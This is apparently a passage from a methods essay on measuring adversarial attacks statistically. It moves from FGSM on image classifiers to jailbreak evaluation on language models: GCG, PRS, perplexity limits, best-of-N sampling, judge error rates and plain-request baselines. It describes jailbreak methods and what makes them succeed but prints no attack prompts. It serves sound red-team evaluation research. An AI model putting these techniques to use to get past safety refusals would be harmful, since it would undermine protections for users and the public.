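### How much does a score vary from run to run?

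FGSM involves no randomness, so two runs on the same network and images should give the same success rate, apart from tiny rounding effects. When Carlini ran DeepSec's version 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points.

He doesn't say where the variation came from, but it is too large to be independent chance on each image. Even if the attack's success on each of 1,000 images were a separate coin toss, the standard deviation would be only 1.6 percentage points, so something must have affected many images together. One possible cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, which the code may have left running during the attack. Whatever the cause, running FGSM twice would have revealed a problem.

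If two attacks each have a standard deviation of 6.8 points, the difference between single runs of them has a standard deviation of 9.6 points. They would have to differ by about 19 points before one run of each was convincing. Carlini concludes that many of DeepSec's comparisons between attacks would not be statistically significant. The effect of the FGSM bug is too large to attribute to this chance variation, because 66% is almost five standard deviations above 32.7%.

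The draft critique reports that DeepSec's code gave 38.3% instead of the published 30.4%, and calls the difference statistically significant. If each figure came from a single run, a gap of 7.9 points would be quite ordinary. The final version dropped the claim.

Two kinds of variation are easy to confuse. The first comes from the choice of images. A deterministic attack that succeeds on 500 of 1,000 images has a 95% margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points, because another 1,000 images would give a somewhat different success rate. Rerunning the attack on the same images doesn't reduce this margin, but using 10,000 images cuts it to about 1 point.

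The second comes from random seeds, the numbers that determine random choices such as starting points and resizing. If the attack draws new random numbers for every image, most of this variation averages out over a large test set. But a seed can also affect how a network or a perturbation generator is trained, which can change the results on every test image. Wong and colleagues trained ten MNIST networks with one kind of random start, and robust accuracy varied enormously among them. Testing on more digits would not have reduced that variation.

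It is a mistake to treat an attack run with ten seeds on 1,000 images as 10,000 independent observations. Doing so would shrink the apparent margin of error from 3.1 points to 1 without adding any images. An image can count as a success if any of the ten seeds works, but only if the baseline also gets ten tries.

### A two-point difference on 1,000 images

Suppose a new attack succeeds on 520 of 1,000 images and the baseline on 500. Is the difference of 2 points real?

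If the two attacks had been tested on separate sets of 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or 2.2 points. The 95% margin would then be 4.4 points, so a 2-point difference could easily be due to chance.

But researchers nearly always run both attacks on the same images, and then the relevant figures are these:

| | Baseline succeeds | Baseline fails |
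|---|---|---|
| New attack succeeds | 490 | 30 |
| New attack fails | 10 | 470 |

On 960 of the images the attacks do equally well, so those images don't help to decide which is better. Of the other 40, the new attack wins 30 and the baseline 10. If the attacks were equally good, each of the 40 would be a fair coin toss. McNemar's test compares the two counts:

z = (30 − 10) / √(30 + 10) ≈ 3.2

A result at least this lopsided, in either direction, would occur by chance about once in 450 tries. The 95% margin on the difference has shrunk from 4.4 points to about 1.2 without any extra images.

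The success rates alone are not enough for this test. If the new attack alone had succeeded on 210 images and the baseline alone on 190, the rates could still be 52% and 50%, but z would be 20/√400 = 1, which is too small to indicate a difference. A reader needs these two counts or the result for each image, and most tables of success rates give neither.

The test accounts only for variation between images, with the networks and seeds held fixed. If either attack uses randomness, the researcher should repeat the comparison with several seeds and check that the difference keeps its sign. Testing the same 1,000 images on twelve networks doesn't give 12,000 independent results, since an image that is easy to attack on one network tends to be easy on others.

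Trying many versions of an attack can make one look better than the baseline by chance. If 20 versions are all exactly as good as the baseline, on average one will still differ from it "significantly" at the usual 5% level. If the researcher uses one set of images to pick the best version, the final comparison needs a different set.

A small p-value doesn't rule out faulty code or mismatched samples. DeepSec's error of more than 30 points for FGSM would have been statistically significant under any test.

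### What a results table needs

Most of this fits in a few extra rows. For the invented comparison above, with a transfer attack that averages 30 gradients in each of ten steps, the table could be:

| | Baseline | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Images tried, all classified correctly beforehand | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Successes | 500 | 520 |
| Successes where the other attack failed | 10 | 30 |
| Gradient evaluations per image | 300 | 300 |
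| Standard deviation over five seeds (points) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Plain FGSM in this code, successes | 310 | |
| Plain FGSM in a second library, same weights | 311 | |

The second-to-last row also gives the reader the simplest reference, and together with the last row it shows that the code can compute a gradient correctly. The text around the table then has to state:

- the norm, ε and the pixel scale
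- the exact weights and preprocessing of every network, and its accuracy on clean pictures
- the attacker's aim, which labels the attack used, and what counts as a success
- the loss, step size, number of steps and restarts for both attacks, as the code actually ran them
- how the researcher chose the images and settings, and how many versions of the attack they tried.

Publishing the adversarial pictures, with the result for each one, is better still. Other people can then check the size of every perturbation, run the pictures through the network and recount the successes, even if the attack code no longer works. They still need to rerun the baseline to check whether it was as strong as it should have been.

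## Comparing attacks on language models

Success is harder to check for attacks on language models than for attacks on image classifiers. An attack on an image classifier works if the network gives the wrong label, so two researchers who run the same altered picture through the same network will agree on the result. Most attacks on language models are jailbreaks, inputs that get a chatbot to answer a request it would normally refuse, such as a request for help with a crime. The answer is free text, so a person or another model has to decide whether it is harmful.

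Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that attacks are harder to define, carry out and measure for language models than for image classifiers.

### Why there is no sign step for text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. It turns each token into a vector, and the loss has a gradient with respect to that vector. An attacker could apply the FGSM formula to the vector, but only the vectors of listed tokens correspond to text, and a sign step almost never produces one of them.

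In an invented model with two numbers per token, "cat" is at (0.2, 0.5) and its nearest neighbour, "dog", is at (0.6, 0.1). A sign step of 0.1 moves "cat" to (0.3, 0.4), which matches no token. The nearest token is still "cat", so rounding to the nearest token undoes the attack. A step of 0.4 could reach "dog" exactly, but the gradient at "cat" may poorly predict how the loss changes over that distance.

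Text attacks that use gradients therefore treat them as hints. The best-known, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), uses them to shortlist token changes, which it then tries out. *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG's default settings require 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes per request, or 512 trials per gradient. Rando and colleagues describe such searches as close to random and say that people still find stronger attacks by hand than automated methods do.

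Text has no natural epsilon. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a translation can change every token and keep the meaning. Image attacks need a limit because a large change to a picture can change its correct label. A chatbot should never give a harmful answer, whatever the input, so researchers usually allow any input.

### A fluency limit in place of epsilon

In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) limit how unnatural a jailbreak's text may look. They counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of text and code, and used the counts to estimate the probability of each token given the one before it. The perplexity of a passage is 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities, so gibberish has high perplexity. A jailbreak is valid only if every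 run of eight tokens has a perplexity below 38,276, a limit that 99.9% of natural text meets.

This limit restricts odd wording but not meaning. Its effect also depends on the language, since the filter rejected 0.3% of a set of requests in English and 68.7% of the same requests in Finnish.

Boreiko and colleagues ran five attacks on ten models with 300 requests, first without the limit and then with each attack adapted to search within it. Average success rates were:

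| Attack | No limit (%) | Adapted to the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89 | 82 |
| GCG | 28 | 24 |
| AutoDAN | 22 | 19 |
| PAIR | 13 | 13 |
| BEAST | 10 | 10 |

The last three attacks were designed to produce natural-sounding text, but PRS and GCG were not, and the filter cut their success almost to zero unless they were adapted to it. A comparison that applied the filter without adapting the attacks would have ranked PRS and GCG last, although they were the two strongest.

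PRS finds its token changes by trial and error, without gradients, and beats GCG by 58 points. But PRS also wraps the request in a fixed template and GCG does not, so the gap is weaker evidence against using gradients than it appears. A matched baseline would give GCG the same template.

The study measures computation in floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps. This suits text attacks better than counting passes, because some use a second language model to write prompts. But each attack had its own stopping rule, so the rates in the table were not measured at the same computation budget.

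A small compute budget can also make a defence look stronger than it is. On 50 requests to Llama 2 7B, PRS succeeded 62% of the time under both the limit based on token pairs and a limit based on the model's own perplexity, but the second took about 4.5 times as much computation. An evaluator who stopped at the smaller budget could have concluded that the perplexity limit was safer.

### The unmodified request as the simplest attack

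An unmodified request can replace FGSM as the baseline that needs the least computation. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent 264 requests to eight models, first as written and then in versions altered by known attacks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, so the attacks added 7.57 percentage points. Without the unmodified requests, a reader would attribute the full 18.65% to the attacks.

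Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. They may have rejected the jailbreak because of its form or misinterpreted the altered request, or the judges may have made mistakes. The three smallest models got worse by about 21 points on average. The average change for the other five, counting each model equally, was about zero, which the overall figure does not show.

Some requests are too harmless to test an attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, looked at a published set of 160 "harmful" requests that succeeded 31% to 52% of the time with no attack, depending on the model. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, they found only one that would clearly break the provider's policy if the model answered it. Such requests inflate an attack's score, much like images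 that the classifier already gets wrong.

### One try against fifty

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. If each independent try succeeds 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

A best-of-50 score therefore cannot be compared fairly with a single-try score. Under the same assumptions, an attack needs only a 1.8% chance of success per try to reach 60% over 50 tries. It would then appear stronger than an attack that succeeds 30% of the time in a single try.

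Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that gave one attack far more tries than the other. Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the sampling settings, had scored 89% on Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG. But it sampled eight responses at each of 49 settings and kept the best of the 392, while GCG was given only one response. If a request had a 1% chance of succeeding on each try, at least one of 392 tries would succeed 98% of the time.

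In the repeated experiment, single-try success stayed around 20% at all but the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the sampling is), while best-of-49 success rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, but raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which is often enough for at least one success in 49 tries.

The figure of 92% assumes that all requests are equally hard. The result can be very different when they aren't, even with the same average on one try:

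| How success is spread over the requests | One try (%) | 50 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Every request succeeds 5% of the time | 5 | 92 |
| Difficulty varies smoothly (beta distribution, α = 1, β = 19) | 5 | 72 |
| Half succeed 10% of the time, the rest never | 5 | 50 |
| One in ten succeeds half the time, the rest never | 5 | 10 |

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports this slowdown in real data. For all but one of the models tested, extra tries improved the average success rate over requests much more slowly than the success rate on any single request. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) fits a beta distribution to a few tries per request to estimate the success rate over many tries. For such a distribution, the expected success rate over N tries is 1 − B(α, β + N)/B(α, β), where B is the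 beta function. In the second row this comes to 50/69, or 72%.

An attack that gets N tries should be compared with the plain request sampled N times, and a complicated jailbreak that doesn't clearly beat this baseline hasn't justified its complexity. Chouldechova and colleagues tested the baseline on Llama 2 7B with the 160 requests described above. Sampling each request 50 times at a high temperature succeeded on 83% of them. An earlier study had tested 17 jailbreaks on the same model with about 50 tries each. The best scored 88%, and most scored below 60%. The 5-point gap between the best jailbreak and the baseline means little, because the two studies used different judges and many of the requests were barely harmful.

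Repeated sampling also worked on a set of 50 more clearly harmful requests. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found no successes when they sent each request to Llama 2 7B once. When they took 100 samples per request, a judge model counted a success on half of the requests.

They also reversed a ranking by changing the number of tries. On the model Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request beat a fictional-scenario attack by 32 points when it could collect up to 25 responses and its rival got one. With at most five each, it lost by 50 points. (The rewriting attack also went from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.)

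Giving two attacks the same number of tries doesn't show which is more practical. Beyer and colleagues point out that a provider could notice someone sending hundreds of nearly identical requests, whereas an optimised prompt may need to be sent only once. Repeated tries were already a problem for image classifiers. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reports that random defences can be more vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying.

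### Who decides what counts as a success

Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks on three models in three ways. Keyword matching counts any response that contains no listed refusal phrase. A small classifier, trained on human preferences, gives each response a risk score. The third judge is a language model, Qwen3, which checks whether the response refuses and how specific and convincing it is. These are average success rates for four of the attacks and for plain requests:

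| Attack | Keywords (%) | Classifier (%) | Qwen3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR (automated rewriting) | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| Unmodified request | 12.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |

Translation is the best of the eight attacks on the first two measures and the worst on the third, on which it does worse than no attack. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna responses that the researchers reviewed, the model merely translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal, but it doesn't help anyone commit a crime.

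The classifier scores translation far higher than Qwen3 does and the fictional scenario far lower, so the judges don't differ only in strictness. Without human labels for the same responses, we can't tell how often each judge is wrong.

### How judge errors create a winner

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for single-try scores. If an attack truly succeeds at rate a, the judge detects a share t of the successes, and it wrongly flags a share f of the failures, then the expected score is

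ta + f(1 − a)

Suppose that two attacks each succeed 10% of the time and that the judge detects 90% of the successes. It wrongly flags 5% of the first attack's failures and 15% of the second's, perhaps because the second produces confusing text. The scores are then

- First attack: 0.9 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 13.5%
- Second attack: 0.9 × 10% + 0.15 × 90% = 22.5%

The second attack appears 9 points better, but the whole difference comes from the judge's errors. Testing more requests would only make this false difference look more certain. A researcher who knows the judge's error rates can recover the true success rate as (score − f)/(t − f), which gives 10% for both attacks.

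Overall accuracy is not enough to evaluate a judge, because judges with similar accuracy can give different success rates for the same attack. Boreiko and colleagues compared several judges with human labels for 2,000 responses. Two of them had accuracies of 92% and 91%, but the first marked 4% of failed attacks as successes and missed 18% of real successes. For the second, these rates were 10% and 6%. If an attack truly succeeded 10% of the time, the first judge would measure a success rate of 11.8% and the second 18.4%.

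Repeated tries greatly increase the effect of false alarms on the score. If an attack never works but the judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly marking each response as a success, the best-of-50 score is again 92%. Real errors tend to cluster on particular requests, so the effect should be smaller, but it always favours the attack with more tries.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes what may be a real case. Human labelers reviewed 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful and found that only 1,437 of them, or 22%, were. (The paper prints 78% beside the 1,437, apparently by mistake.) In one comparison, best-of-N, an attack that samples many slightly altered versions of a request, had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that were harmful.

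In the invented example, that correction would give 9% for both attacks, so they would tie again, but it would leave out the successes the judge missed. It may also understate how often best-of-N succeeds when a request has several flagged responses, since only one of them needs to be a real success.

The paper's main finding, that judges do little better than a coin flip, also calls for some caution. The researchers labelled only responses that one judge had already flagged, so their sample left out the many plain refusals, which are easy to classify. This may explain much of the gap between the paper's results and the accuracies above 90% that Boreiko and colleagues measured.

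Beyer and colleagues ran two popular judges on 5.27 million responses and found biases of up to 25% for particular attacks. For new attacks, they recommend checking about 100 responses by hand. A sample of 100 failed responses from each attack would be just enough to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 5% from one of 15%, but not from one of 8%.

### Which checks from images still work

Rerunning the baseline matters at least as much for language models as for images. Boreiko and colleagues report 10% success for GCG on Llama 3.1 8B. Beyer and colleagues got between 71% and 85% from the same attack on the same model, depending on details like the hidden formatting around the request and the model's numerical precision. With no system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), the rate was 47%. The two studies used different system messages, and Beyer's team counted an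 attack as successful if it worked at any step of the search, which effectively gives it many tries.

Sample sizes for language models are usually smaller than for images, often 50 to 150 requests, because each attack takes so much computation. At 50% success on 50 requests, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. Testing both attacks on the same requests and counting the requests on which only one succeeds helps, as it does for images.

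Code for attacks on language models is harder to check than code for FGSM, because sampled text has no exact answer that a second library should reproduce. In Beyer and colleagues' experiments, one misplaced space token, invisible in the printed text, cut GCG's success by 28%. They suggest comparing the model's output with the intended text token by token.

Rando and colleagues note that companies update closed models without announcing it, so a baseline score from last year may belong to a model that no longer exists. Running both attacks during the same period reduces this problem. Saving every response, including those from failed attacks, lets other people rescore them with a better judge even after the model is gone.

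A high success rate can also be useless for comparing models. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against safe and unsafe models alike can't be used to distinguish them. One that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones can distinguish them in very few runs. With enough tries and a lenient judge, almost any attack can reach a high success rate against both kinds of model, and so can the plain request. For example, 100 samples were enough to "break" Llama 2, as judged by keyword matching, on every plain request that Nguyen and colleagues sent.
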